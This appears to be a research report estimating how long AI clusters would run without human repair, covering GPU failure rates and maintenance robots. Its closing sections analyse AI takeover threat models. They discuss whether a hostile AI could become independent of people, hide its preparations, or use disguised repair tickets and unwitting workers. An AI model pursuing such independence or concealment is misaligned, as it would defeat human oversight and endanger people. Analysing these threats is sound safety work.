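Vishwanath and colleagues' server container is the closest published precedent. They assumed that 5 percent of the servers would fail each year and that the container could lose 15 percent of them, and calculated that it would last 3.25 to 3.5 years. Under this report's middle assumptions, an AI cluster would reach a 15 percent loss in five months. Nearly all of the difference comes from the inputs. Vishwanath and colleagues' servers were ordinary machines drawing about 100 watts, and their assumed failure rate was about a fifth of IBM's lowest figure.

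*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) predicts that unrepaired failures in sealed capsules like Microsoft's Project Natick would compound over deployments of two years or more, making the capsules perform progressively worse than similar clusters on land. It gives no failure rate. After two years, under 1 percent of servers would be dead at Natick's rate, compared with 38 percent at the bottom of IBM's range. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI servers than for the servers Microsoft sank, unless sealing AI servers helps as much as it seems to have helped Natick's.

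Other published figures estimate how long a GPU lasts rather than how long a site could run. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, and adds that the electricity grid and the chip supply chain also need people. If that were the average time to permanent failure, the annual failure rate would be 14 to 20 percent, about twice the Llama 3 upper bound. The estimate may instead reflect how long owners find a GPU worth keeping.

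GPUs probably last longer under load than the three-year maximum that is often claimed. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted an unnamed architect at Google. Even if three years were the average life rather than the maximum, GPUs would fail nearly four times as fast as the Llama 3 bound allows. Half of all eight-GPU servers would then have a dead GPU after three months, which operators would have noticed.

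### Why these estimates could be too short or too long

Most of the data behind these estimates count interruptions, many of which leave nothing broken. In Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues found between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, but automatic checks and repairs returned many of the servers to service. Treating every failure as permanent would therefore be far too pessimistic, since it would mean losing half the servers in between 40 days and nine months. This problem affects the low estimate most. It also affects the middle one, because IBM's rate doesn't separate dead parts from faults that a reset would clear.

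Failures may also be concentrated in a few bad servers. In their simulator, Pattabiraman and colleagues make a minority of servers fail much more often than the rest. Once those servers have failed, the others last longer than the average failure rate implies. If a tenth of the servers caused half of the faults at the Llama 3 upper bound, GPU faults would take 18 months to halve the number of working servers, instead of just under a year.

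Running the GPUs at lower power should slow their ageing, but it also reduces their speed, which can cancel the benefit if the site needs much of its original capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that GPUs at 60 percent power run at 80 percent of their normal speed and that server faults fall by half. The site would then need 62.5 percent of its GPUs working to deliver half its original capacity, and it would drop below that level after 21 months, the same as at full power. If it needed only 1 percent of its original capacity, the same change would extend service from 6.5 years to almost nine.

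The most serious weakness is the assumption of a constant failure rate, because data from a cluster's first year can't show what comes later. In a Weibull distribution, an exponent $k$ below 1 means that the failure rate falls with age. The hard-drive data that Vishwanath and colleagues cite gave a $k$ of 0.71, while GPUs losing their connections on Titan gave about 5. Suppose that GPU faults would remove about 9 percent of GPUs in the first year in each case, and that software retires GPUs one at a time:

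| Weibull exponent | Time until half the GPUs have failed |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 18 years |
| 1 | 7.7 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years |

An observer who counted only the GPUs lost by the end of the first year would see the same number in all three rows.

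## Robots that repair and replace computing hardware

The estimates of unattended running time assume that neither people nor robots touch the hardware. Robots already work in data centers, but they mostly carry, count and watch things. Meta and Microsoft are testing robots that plug in cables and reseat parts. There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot replacing a liquid-cooled GPU tray in a working data center, although replacing the tray is the usual repair for a dead GPU in the newest racks.

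Data centers have long used tape autoloaders, machines that swap backup tapes, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026). The job suits a machine because every tape has the same shape and its own slot. Some sites now also use robots to move whole racks. In 2023 Meta showed motorized carts for loads of up to 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. The technology site tbreak reports that a self-driving tugger now moves racks at several Meta facilities and a wheeled robot tracks inventory. Robot dogs patrol data centers across the United States, according to Fortune (2026).

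| Task | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loading backup tapes | Routine |
| Patrolling halls, tracking inventory | Routine at some sites |
| Moving whole racks | Routine at some sites |
| Looking for failed equipment | On trial at Meta |
| Pressing power buttons | In use for small computers, on trial for servers |
| Swapping network cables | On trial at Meta |
| Reseating components | On trial at Meta |
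| Reseating and cleaning optical transceivers | Shown in Microsoft's laboratories |
| Replacing GPU trays or rack backplanes | No known public demonstration |
| Disconnecting, refilling and bleeding coolant lines | No known public demonstration |
| Repairing pumps, chillers and switchgear | No known public demonstration |

The jobs at the top of the table don't involve anything flexible, pressurized or electrically live. A rack on wheels is rigid and stands in a known place, whereas a cable bends when a robot touches it. A badly closed coolant coupling can leak onto a circuit board, and a mistake in the main switchgear can cut power to a hall.

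### Meta's trials in Iowa and Ohio

The most detailed account of robots doing maintenance comes from WIRED's interviews with current and former Meta workers, which TechRepublic summarizes. Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed machines from Watney Robotics on cabling work at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Machines from ABB reseat components at the Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio. Meta is also testing an arm from Kinova that switches servers off and on again.

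According to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, the Ohio machine is a kind of scissor lift with a robotic arm, and Meta has already deployed a finger-like device that presses the power button on small computers such as Mac minis.

The Watney robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Other Meta robots have more basic problems. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and with cables in their way, and their grayscale cameras can't distinguish a green indicator light from a red one. Workers complain about the time robots spend charging and have to move some robots between buildings by hand.

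Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling that NVIDIA's GB300 systems need. This is a serious limitation because large AI sites have been installing those systems. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the Ohio site uses B300 chips, which belong to the same generation. Helen Oleynikova, the head of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

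Three publications report one worker's 80 percent estimate differently. TechRepublic says a successful cable-swapping system could eliminate up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. TechRadar describes robots replacing 80 percent of technicians, and Information Age refers to tasks that fill 80 percent of many workers' days. TechRepublic's version is the narrowest, but it is still one person's guess about a system that doesn't work yet. Meta's spokesperson responded that "we need more workers, not fewer". The estimate and the spokesperson's statement could both be right, since Meta could employ fewer people at each site while building many more sites.

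Robots that did 80 percent of the server work would also extend unattended running by less than one might expect. Under the middle assumptions for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, robots that fixed 80 percent of server and network faults but couldn't maintain the cooling would extend training at nearly full size from three months to seven and a half, and service at half capacity from 21 months to 23. This assumes that the robots never break down or run out of parts. In both cases the neglected cooling becomes the limit. If the robots could also stop the cooling from deteriorating, by changing filters, cleaning coils and treating water, service at half capacity would last 3.8 years.

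### Why cables defeat ordinary grasping

Microsoft's researchers began with the network because it has many links and they fail often. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of repairs. A technician first reseats the transceiver, which restarts the module and can improve a corroded electrical contact. If the link soon fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber. The next steps are to replace the transceiver and the cable, and finally the network adapter or switch. Microsoft has built prototype robots for reseating and cleaning. It is not working on robots to replace whole fibers, because that usually means laying a new fiber beside and above the racks.

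The hard part of reseating a transceiver is reaching it. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues note in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding and Planning* that one switch can hold up to 96 transceivers and that a rack can contain hundreds of optical cables. A robot normally maps the objects in front of it and plans a path that touches none of them, but among cables there may be no such path. The cables are also thin and look alike, so software has trouble matching points between different cameras' images. When the gripper pushes one cable, others may move with it and make the map inaccurate. If the gripper closes on a neighboring cable as well as the target, it may damage a working link.

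The robot pushes some cables aside on purpose. Two cameras first photograph the pull tab, the strip that people use to pull a transceiver out, and software marks five points on it. To map the cables, the robot photographs the switch from more than 50 positions and builds a three-dimensional model, which takes a few minutes. A rougher model of the area around the target needs only about six images and takes seconds.

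The software then searches a grid of possible gripper positions for the shortest path to a point just below the pull tab. The gripper may push cables sideways or down, but the software rejects any step that would push a cable forward or up, because the gripper has to end up with only the target's cable above it. A cable pushed up would stay above the gripper, which might then close on it. The approach counts as successful if the gripper's tip stops within a millimeter of the planned point and no other cable is above the gripper.

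*CRAFT*, the web page of Microsoft's data center robotics team, describes another method that uses two arms. One arm slides a tool modeled on chopsticks between the cables to open a gap in front of a port, and the other arm then inserts the transceiver. Because the first arm doesn't grip the cables, it needs neither a force sensor nor a separate plan for each cable.

Hong and colleagues report that when technicians move fibers to reach a part, those fibers can briefly lose data even if nothing breaks. A robot could signal in advance which cables it will touch, so that software can move traffic to other links first. If bumps from technicians partly explain why servers on land failed more often than those in Microsoft's underwater cylinder, a careful robot would also cause fewer new faults than a person does.

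### Finding the port by touch

A gripper holding a connector often blocks the cameras' view of the port. Small errors in the estimated position can then leave the connector pressing against the metal beside the port. Robots solve this by using touch to find the port.

*AI-based Framework for Robust Model-Based Connector Mating in Robotic Wire Harness Installation* (2025) describes a simple way for a robot to find a socket by touch. The robot moves the plug to a trial position and pushes it gently forward. If the plug meets resistance, the robot backs off and tries the next position. If the plug travels the full distance without meeting the expected resistance, the robot has found the socket. The software chooses trial positions based on the usual distribution of the robot's position errors, so the robot finds the socket sooner than it would by searching in a fixed pattern.

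To push the plug home without jamming it, Microsoft uses admittance control, which converts measured force into movement. In a simplified form, the arm's speed in each direction is

$$v = \frac{F_\text{target} - F_\text{measured}}{b},$$

where $F_\text{measured}$ is how hard the plug is pressing in that direction and $b$ sets how quickly the arm responds. For illustration, let $b$ be 500 newtons per meter per second and the forward target 5 newtons. With nothing in the way, the plug advances at 10 millimeters per second. It slows as resistance builds and stops when it presses with 5 newtons. The sideways target is zero, so if the plug presses on one wall of the port with 1 newton, the arm moves it away from that wall at 2 millimeters per second. The plug centers itself as it goes in.

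*Cable Routing and Assembly using Tactile-driven Motion Primitives* (2023) reports that a robot arm inserted a connector in 48 of 50 attempts when it used a touch sensor in its gripper, and in none of 50 without the sensor.

Force readings can be misleading because they don't show which part of the robot is touching the equipment. *Contact Harness* (2026) gives an AI agent control of a robot arm and instructions for inserting a connector. The agent has to zero the force sensors before contact, then check in every camera view that the connector's tip, not the robot's fingers, is touching the socket.

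### How often the robots succeed

In Microsoft's reseating experiments, the robot succeeded in 25 of 30 real trials (83.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 65 to 94 percent). It succeeded in 92.6 percent of 1,000 simulated scenes, but the simulation was an easier test because the software had the exact cable positions and the gripper only had to reach the transceiver. In the real trials, the robot also had to find the cables and reseat the module.

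Most of the real failures happened at the edges of the switch, where ties gather the cables into bundles. This limits what retries can achieve, because if a bundle blocks a port, the second attempt will probably fail too. The chance of three failures in a row is therefore probably higher than the 1 in 216 expected if each attempt failed independently one time in six. The experiments also covered only moderate clutter, with a single row of cables. The software made errors with black pull tabs in dark surroundings, and the cameras didn't work for transceivers mounted on their side or upside down.

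Microsoft has since shown its robots removing and replacing every connector on a GB200 GPU switch, and reports a high success rate without giving a number. A robot would need a 98.9 percent success rate per connector to have an even chance of finishing a switch with 64 connectors without a failure. The demonstration doesn't establish such a rate, since Microsoft doesn't say how many runs it took or whether the robot retried.

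Researchers at the chipmaker Analog Devices got lower figures with a robot that learned by imitation. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes their test board, which resembles a rack's fiber panel. The robot had to pull out a connector, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. People guided the arm through about 100 demonstrations of each step. The researchers then ran 48 trials with each of six camera arrangements. The combined success rate for grasping and inserting was 76 percent with the best arrangement and 36 percent with a single camera.

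The board was otherwise empty because the robot's two-finger gripper couldn't work between closely packed cables. He and his colleagues had first tried conventional programming on a related task. It worked under controlled conditions, but a change in lighting could disrupt it, and a similar connector with a different number of contacts required substantial reprogramming. The learned method adapts more easily, though a real rack would be much harder to work in than the board.

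Robots are further along at cleaning fiber connections than at reaching them. Microsoft's cleaning robot separates the fiber from the transceiver, inspects both, cleans them and reconnects them. It inspects an eight-fiber connector in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole job takes a few minutes when a second robot unplugs and replugs the transceiver. If the parts still fail inspection after cleaning, the robot requests human help.

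A robot's speed matters less than these success rates, because tests and waiting take up most of an outage. Taking two hours over a repair instead of one would barely lengthen it. Robots can also work more hours than technicians. The four-hour repairs assumed for 100,000 GPUs add up to 36,000 hours a year at the Llama 3 upper bound, which is enough work for 20 technicians. If each robot worked 3,500 hours a year, ten or eleven could do the same work at human speed, or about 21 at half that speed. An operator would want extra robots for busy periods.

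### Hardware designed for robots

Most data center hardware is designed for people to handle. Under NVIDIA's cabling guidelines, staff should hold a connector between thumb and index finger to insert it, and use the pull tab only to remove it. A robot may therefore need a different grip for each task, in a gap that is already tight for fingers.

Hong and colleagues found that the variety of parts was one of their biggest problems. Large cloud companies use tens of transceiver designs. Standards specify the electrical contacts and the latch, but the end that people hold varies in shape, color, material and stiffness. Fiber ends also vary, with some cut at an 8-degree angle and others flat. Reducing this variety could help robots as much as better grippers would.

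Blind-mate connectors require less dexterity because they align themselves as a part slides into place, so nobody has to see them or reach behind the rack. The trays in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks already plug into the NVLink backplane this way, and the Vera Rubin trays have no internal cables. Someone still has to unplug the network cables and deal with the coolant. People also still have to work on the backplane itself, and Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack* requires a trained technician.

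*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* goes much further, because its robots would have no person nearby to help. Each replaceable part has standard grip points, and the robot grips it before any connector separates. Wide guides roughly align the part, and precise ones then seat it. Power contacts carry no power when they separate, and coolant couplings seal on both sides. The latch signals whether it has closed, and the robot can use a second release if it jams. A memory chip in the part records how often and how forcefully robots have plugged it in, which could reveal a worn connector.

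The robots, special fittings and access space would account for about 6 to 10 percent of the orbital cluster's mass. On Earth the extra weight would hardly matter, but the access space would take up room in racks that designers have packed as tightly as possible. Operators also couldn't easily add the fittings and access space to racks they already own.

Some equipment already combines robots with the hardware they handle. Several companies sell robotic patch panels, which move fiber connections between ports without a technician. Microsoft's Project Silica, an experimental archive that stores data in glass, uses small robots to carry the glass between shelves and readers. Its designers developed the glass, shelves and robots together. Nokia Bell Labs has instead developed a mobile robot that switches fibers and checks that the new path works.

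Hong and colleagues think the human shape is wrong for most of the work, even though a humanoid robot could use the same tools and aisles as a person and so might avoid the need for redesign. Racks can be 52 units high, or about 2.3 meters, and even skilled technicians struggle to remove heavy equipment above their heads. Fingers fit so badly between dense cables that technicians sometimes pull on the cable instead. Microsoft prefers many small robots that share common parts and stay within a rack or a row. Each specialized robot can do only the jobs its designers planned for, so unusual faults still need a person or a more versatile robot.

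### The jobs robots can't finish

At the orbital model's rate of 400 jobs per megawatt per year, a 1-gigawatt site would have 400,000 jobs a year. If robots couldn't finish even a small share of these, after retries and help from other robots, many jobs would remain.

| Jobs that robots finish | Unfinished jobs a year | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% | About 67,000 | 183 a day |
| 99% | 4,000 | 11 a day |
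| 99.9% | 400 | About one a day |
| 99.99% | 40 | One every nine days |

The first row applies the result of Microsoft's real reseating trials to every kind of job. Retries would improve that result, but most of the other jobs are probably harder than reseating. Epoch AI puts the computing equipment at Meta's Prometheus site at 471 megawatts. A site that size would have about five unfinished jobs a day at a 99 percent success rate, and about 19 a year at 99.99 percent.

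A site on Earth that only repaired failures would need much less work, since over four-fifths of the orbital jobs are planned replacements. At the failure rates from Delta and from the Llama 3 upper bound, 100,000 GPUs and their links would have between 1,500 and 9,700 faults a year. At 250 megawatts, that is 6 to 39 faults per megawatt. If robots completed 99 percent of jobs, a gigawatt site would have 60 to 390 unfinished jobs a year, or about one a day at most. Cooling work and preventive cleaning would add more jobs.

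An unfinished job can also affect the equipment around it. A tray stuck halfway out of a rack might block its neighbors, and a coolant coupling that failed to close could drain a loop that cools eight racks. The orbital design therefore requires every failed step to leave the part firmly held and electrically safe. If each unfinished job disabled only one computing module, the orbital cluster would lose four of its 200 modules a year at a 99 percent success rate, or 2 percent of its capacity, which an unattended site could tolerate for a long time.

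Hong and colleagues adapt a scale used for self-driving cars. At Level 2, robots do particular tasks under supervision, as in Meta's cabling trials. At Level 3, they complete whole jobs with little supervision, and at Level 4 they do every repair with no people in the halls. Hong and colleagues believe that Levels 3 and 4 will be easier to reach once Level 2 works. This is open to some doubt, because a supervised robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time could already save a lot of labor, while a site without people would need to eliminate nearly all of the remaining failures, including the rarest and strangest ones.

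It would also take a long time to prove that robots had reached 99.99 percent. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one job in 10,000 goes unfinished, an operator would have to observe about 30,000 jobs in a row without an exception, because

$$0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 5\%.$$

A gigawatt site with 400,000 jobs a year would need four weeks for this. If it had only 6,000 repairs a year, it would need five years, and by then the operator might have replaced the racks with a design the robots had never handled.

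### Repairing the robots

Maintenance robots have motors, joints, cameras and batteries that wear out. Hong and colleagues don't want data center technicians to simply become robot technicians. Their small robots share parts, which lowers their cost and makes them easier to fix. At Meta, people still do some of the support work, such as moving robots between buildings.

The orbital model includes a more complete plan for handling broken robots. The robots have tow points so that one can drag another out of the way if it loses power. Their joints, cameras and controllers come off as separate modules. Fixed arms can reach into each other's work areas, and mobile robots bring them parts. Each service area also keeps a complete spare robot or enough modules to build one.

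If the model's 12 major robot parts per megawatt grew in proportion, a gigawatt site would have about 1,200 robot repairs a year. At 8 to 20 hours each, these repairs would fully occupy three to seven robots. The whole fleet in the model is 229 to 333 robots, which is large enough for each to be busy only 60 to 70 percent of the time, so that jobs don't pile up after a burst of failures. Robot repairs would therefore be a small part of the workload. The larger uncertainty is whether robots can repair other robots at all. Turyshev, who built the model, reviews several past servicing missions in space, none of which demonstrated the repair of a disabled maintenance robot.

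A shared fault could stop every robot at a site. In the model's example of a site that needs two robots and has four, independent breakdowns leave fewer than two working only 0.05 percent of the time. If a software bug or a blocked rail also stopped all four for 1 percent of the time, the site would be short of robots about 20 times as often. Engineers could fix a bug remotely, but clearing a blocked rail would require a person or a robot that can still move.

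### Where the spare parts come from

Robots can replace parts only while the site has spares in stock. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 four-GPU trays. A stock of 1,250 spare trays, or 5 percent of that number, would last 51 days at the Llama 3 upper bound for the replacement rate and about 19 months at Delta's rate. To cover five years, the operator would need 45,000 spare trays at the higher rate, more than the cluster itself contains, and 4,000 at the lower rate.

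Large sites can keep somewhat fewer spares per megawatt, because random swings in demand for them partly cancel out. In the orbital model, a one-megawatt cluster needs 21 spare computing modules for six months, while a 100-megawatt cluster needs only about 13 per megawatt. Being larger doesn't help with a shared defect, which can use up the stock far faster than expected and may be present in the spares too, as on Titan.

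After the spares ran out, robots could still reseat loose parts, clean fibers and gather working trays into the same racks. If one GPU in 16 had died at random, only 1 percent of the 72-GPU racks would have every GPU working, but 77 percent of the four-GPU trays would. A robot that could swap trays between racks could therefore fill about three-quarters of the racks with fully working trays, without new parts. It would have to disconnect each tray it moved from the coolant and then refill it, which is one of the jobs robots have not yet demonstrated in public.

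## Whether the need for human repair limits an AI acting against people's wishes

Because people have to repair AI clusters, some writers argue that a hostile AI couldn't afford to get rid of them. The argument has five steps:

1. An AI acting against people's wishes needs working clusters.
2. Clusters decay if nobody repairs them by hand.
3. The hands are human.
4. People could refuse to do the repairs, and would refuse if the AI turned against them.
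5. The AI therefore has a strong reason not to destroy or alienate people, and people keep some control over it.

AI Impacts makes a version of this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky compares losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that the AI would not survive this either, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity and make the chips it would eventually need.

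But the same passage of *AGI Ruin* assumes that a sufficiently capable AI would easily become "independent of human infrastructure". One reader makes this point in a discussion of the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* on the forum LessWrong (TAI means transformative AI), arguing that an AI able to kill everyone at once would have secured its independence first. Both sides can therefore agree that an AI that depended on people would be foolish to kill them, but they disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to stop depending on them.

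In a post, AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it hard to hide its preparations for doing without people. The AI couldn't be confident of running a power grid or a chip factory until it had tried, and people would detect such an attempt much more easily than a lie about its goals. A critic replies that AI Impacts overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The critic accepts that an AI would need people for some time and says the interesting question is how long.

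The argument also applies only to an AI that plans far ahead and understands its own hardware. AI Impacts concedes that an AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, though such an AI would also have less reason to seek power. Another LessWrong reader worries about an AI that is capable enough to do enormous damage but not to foresee that it will need maintenance afterwards. The reader compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The AI's dependence on technicians would not prevent such an accident, although the AI would break down later.

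### How much hardware would be enough

An AI may need much less than a whole cluster to run. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on just a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are also easy to copy to other sites.

Under the middle assumptions, an abandoned cluster of 100,000 GPUs could support large training runs for only about three months, but 1,000 of its GPUs would still be serving a model after six or seven years. If one copy fits on an eight-GPU server, those 1,000 GPUs could run 125 copies. Without repairs, an AI would therefore lose the ability to train bigger successors long before it stopped running.

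Better software could also make up for lost hardware. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In the middle estimate, half the cluster is gone after 1.8 years. Even at the slowest of these rates, what remained could by then do

$$0.5 \times 3^{1.8} \approx 3.6$$

times as much as the whole cluster could at the start. This probably overstates the effect, because the estimates are for training, and researchers achieved those gains with large, well-maintained clusters to experiment on. Software gains would also run out eventually, after which an AI population could grow only by adding hardware. Still, over a year or two, software could improve faster than the hardware decays. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the general point that AI will depend less on physical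 equipment if capable systems come to need fewer resources.

These running times assume that outside power, water and network connections keep working. That is reasonable if only technicians go on strike, but not if everyone is dead, because most power plants need fuel deliveries and operators. In that case the power would probably fail long before the GPUs did, unless the AI had its own supply.

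How much time an AI would need is also disputed. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND writes that to cause extinction, an AI would have to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without human support. He includes the last requirement because some people would survive the initial attack, so the AI would have to continue after society had started to collapse. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years. But it would have that long only if its hardware were maintained. Without people or robots to do this, it would have a few years at most under the middle assumptions.

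### Replacing the chips as well as repairing the site

Repairing a site mostly means swapping parts, which requires spares and someone to install them, but making new GPUs takes an entire industry. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that chip production can involve more than 1,000 steps and that some chips need as many as 500 specialized chemicals. One missing input can stop production.

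Some steps have very few suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names the Dutch company ASML as uniquely important for the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC as central to making and packaging advanced chips. A few Korean and American companies make the high-bandwidth memory. None is self-sufficient, since the chip factories rely on foreign machines and materials, and the machine makers rely on specialized parts from other countries.

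An AI could do without new chips for much longer than it could do without repairs. If GPUs last five to seven years on average, as AI Impacts estimates, and fail at a constant rate, 1 percent of them would still work after 23 to 32 years. That assumes somebody keeps moving the remaining GPUs into working servers with power and cooling. If the GPUs instead wore out at around the same age, say six years with a standard deviation of one year, only 1 percent would still work after a little over eight years.

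To keep a million GPUs running indefinitely, an AI would need 90,000 new ones a year at the upper bound from the Llama 3 run, or 8,000 at the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate. If its machines could make some chips without human help, but fewer than it needed, the number of working GPUs would still fall, but more slowly.

People could also cut off the supply of chips more easily than they could stop repairs. Technicians work at many sites for many employers, while a few factories make virtually all the best AI chips. Barnett recommends preserving this concentration because it leaves governments few places to watch. However, cutting off the supply would do little about the chips already in use, which could run for years.

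### How soon machines could do all the work

Robots are the most direct challenge to the claim that only humans can do the repairs. Current trials are far from disproving it, and forecasts of when robots could do all the work differ by decades.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposes a milestone for AI that no longer needs humans. It would be reached when a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Repairing data centers would be only a small part of the work, which would also include mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, making chips from the wafers and building power stations. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

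In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra repeated the ten-year estimate. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too soon. He put the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at under 10 percent, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee thinks it is largely their bodies. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra suspects the larger problem is the software that controls them, in which case better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, because if so, the obstacle is cost rather than knowledge. Lee concedes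 that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. Data centers would be a good place to try this, because a few companies design most of the racks.

Lee is just as worried about durability. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might need a repair after a few days. Lee's example is Starship, which makes small sidewalk delivery robots. Six years ago, the robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability and the cost of human upkeep are part of the reason.

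The labor of repairing such robots might be manageable. The orbital data center model allows up to 20 hours for each robot repair. If every robot broke down once a week and another robot could fix it in 20 hours, repairs would take up about

$$\frac{20}{168} \approx 12\%$$

of the fleet's time. The parts are a bigger problem. A million robots that each wore out one motor a week would need 52 million motors a year, and other robots would have to make and deliver them.

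Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from how many robots Cotra and Lee think an AI population would need. If factories made 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year, output doubled every year, and none wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years, but 100 million would take more than 13 years. Cotra speaks of needing millions of bodies, so ten years could be enough. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good prototype and 100 million to a billion robots, which fits the same doubling rate, but he thinks that period hasn't started because no prototype is good enough yet.

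The last big disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the profits would be large, since chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already and keep people mainly for when something goes wrong.

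Repair work in data centers offers some support for both views. Diagnostic software already includes some of the technicians' knowledge, but human experts still handle the hardest cases.

If Cotra is right about the profits, companies would openly automate the power plants and chip factories for their own reasons, so an AI wouldn't need to practice in secret. The visible tests that AI Impacts expects to serve as a warning would then look like ordinary business.

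The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects an even faster change. In an interview with Rodriguez, he predicts that superintelligent AI would create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. At that speed, even a cluster that nobody repaired would last long enough under the middle assumptions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions forecasts of this kind, including Cotra's prediction of near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after AI takes over research, and calls for more thought about what it takes to build things. Experience with data center robots so far favors the slower forecasts, though nobody has yet tried the work with AI much more capable than today's.

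Cotra also allows that a superintelligent AI could bypass humanoid robots by inventing a very different technology for building and repairing things. Lee thinks this might take decades. Evidence about today's robots can't settle how long it would take.

### Fewer people, working to instructions

An AI could become much less dependent on people without being self-sufficient. In their debate, Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker milestone, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. The workers would need no special training because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but doubts that people would put up with it.

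Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would still need. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work while a few thousand people handled the rest. Lee thinks it would need closer to tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are spread around the world. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams, even if robots do 99 percent of the work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

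Cotra thinks the number of people an AI would still need matters more than the date it becomes fully self-sufficient. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small group of people who had joined it willingly or been forced to. Cotra wants researchers to map every stage of AI production, work out how many people each stage needs and track the total over time. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

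Data centers themselves already need few staff, perhaps 100 to 200 for 100,000 GPUs. Most of the tens of millions of people must therefore work in power, mining, transport and manufacturing.

In a later post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three further stages for any industry. At adequacy, machines can produce at least a little with no human help. At parity, removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, as it already would in chess. Cotra applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chip factories and power plants, and expects research to reach them first. If that's right, people's control over repairs would matter most while AI could improve its own software without people but still needed them to keep the hardware running.

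### Whether people would refuse

Even while humans do the repairs, this limits a hostile AI only if technicians refuse the work, and they may not know they have a reason to refuse. A repair ticket names a tray and a fault, but it doesn't have to reveal which model the tray was running or what that model was doing. Software already writes many of these tickets, so one written on behalf of a hostile AI could look the same as any other.

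In the comments on an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that large hostile projects would be hard to hide. He wrote that a big factory needs permits and a skilled workforce, that local officials would want to meet the person in charge, and that some workers would get suspicious and report it. This is a good argument about building something new, but it is much weaker for maintaining something that already exists, because the permits are in place and nobody finds it odd that a data center replaces its broken servers.

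Readers of the same article replied that an AI wouldn't need loyal accomplices. People already earn money remotely and hire others they never meet, and warehouse workers pick and pack whatever a computer tells them to. One reader added that whole movements have formed around false beliefs, so needing human help may not reliably stop an AI. Another thought that people would unite as soon as they noticed a common enemy. Both could be right, since people can't unite against an AI until they notice it. AI Impacts defends its argument with a better point, that persuading or coercing a few people wouldn't be enough. The chip supply chain involves a great many people in different countries, and an AI would need nearly all the essential ones to cooperate.

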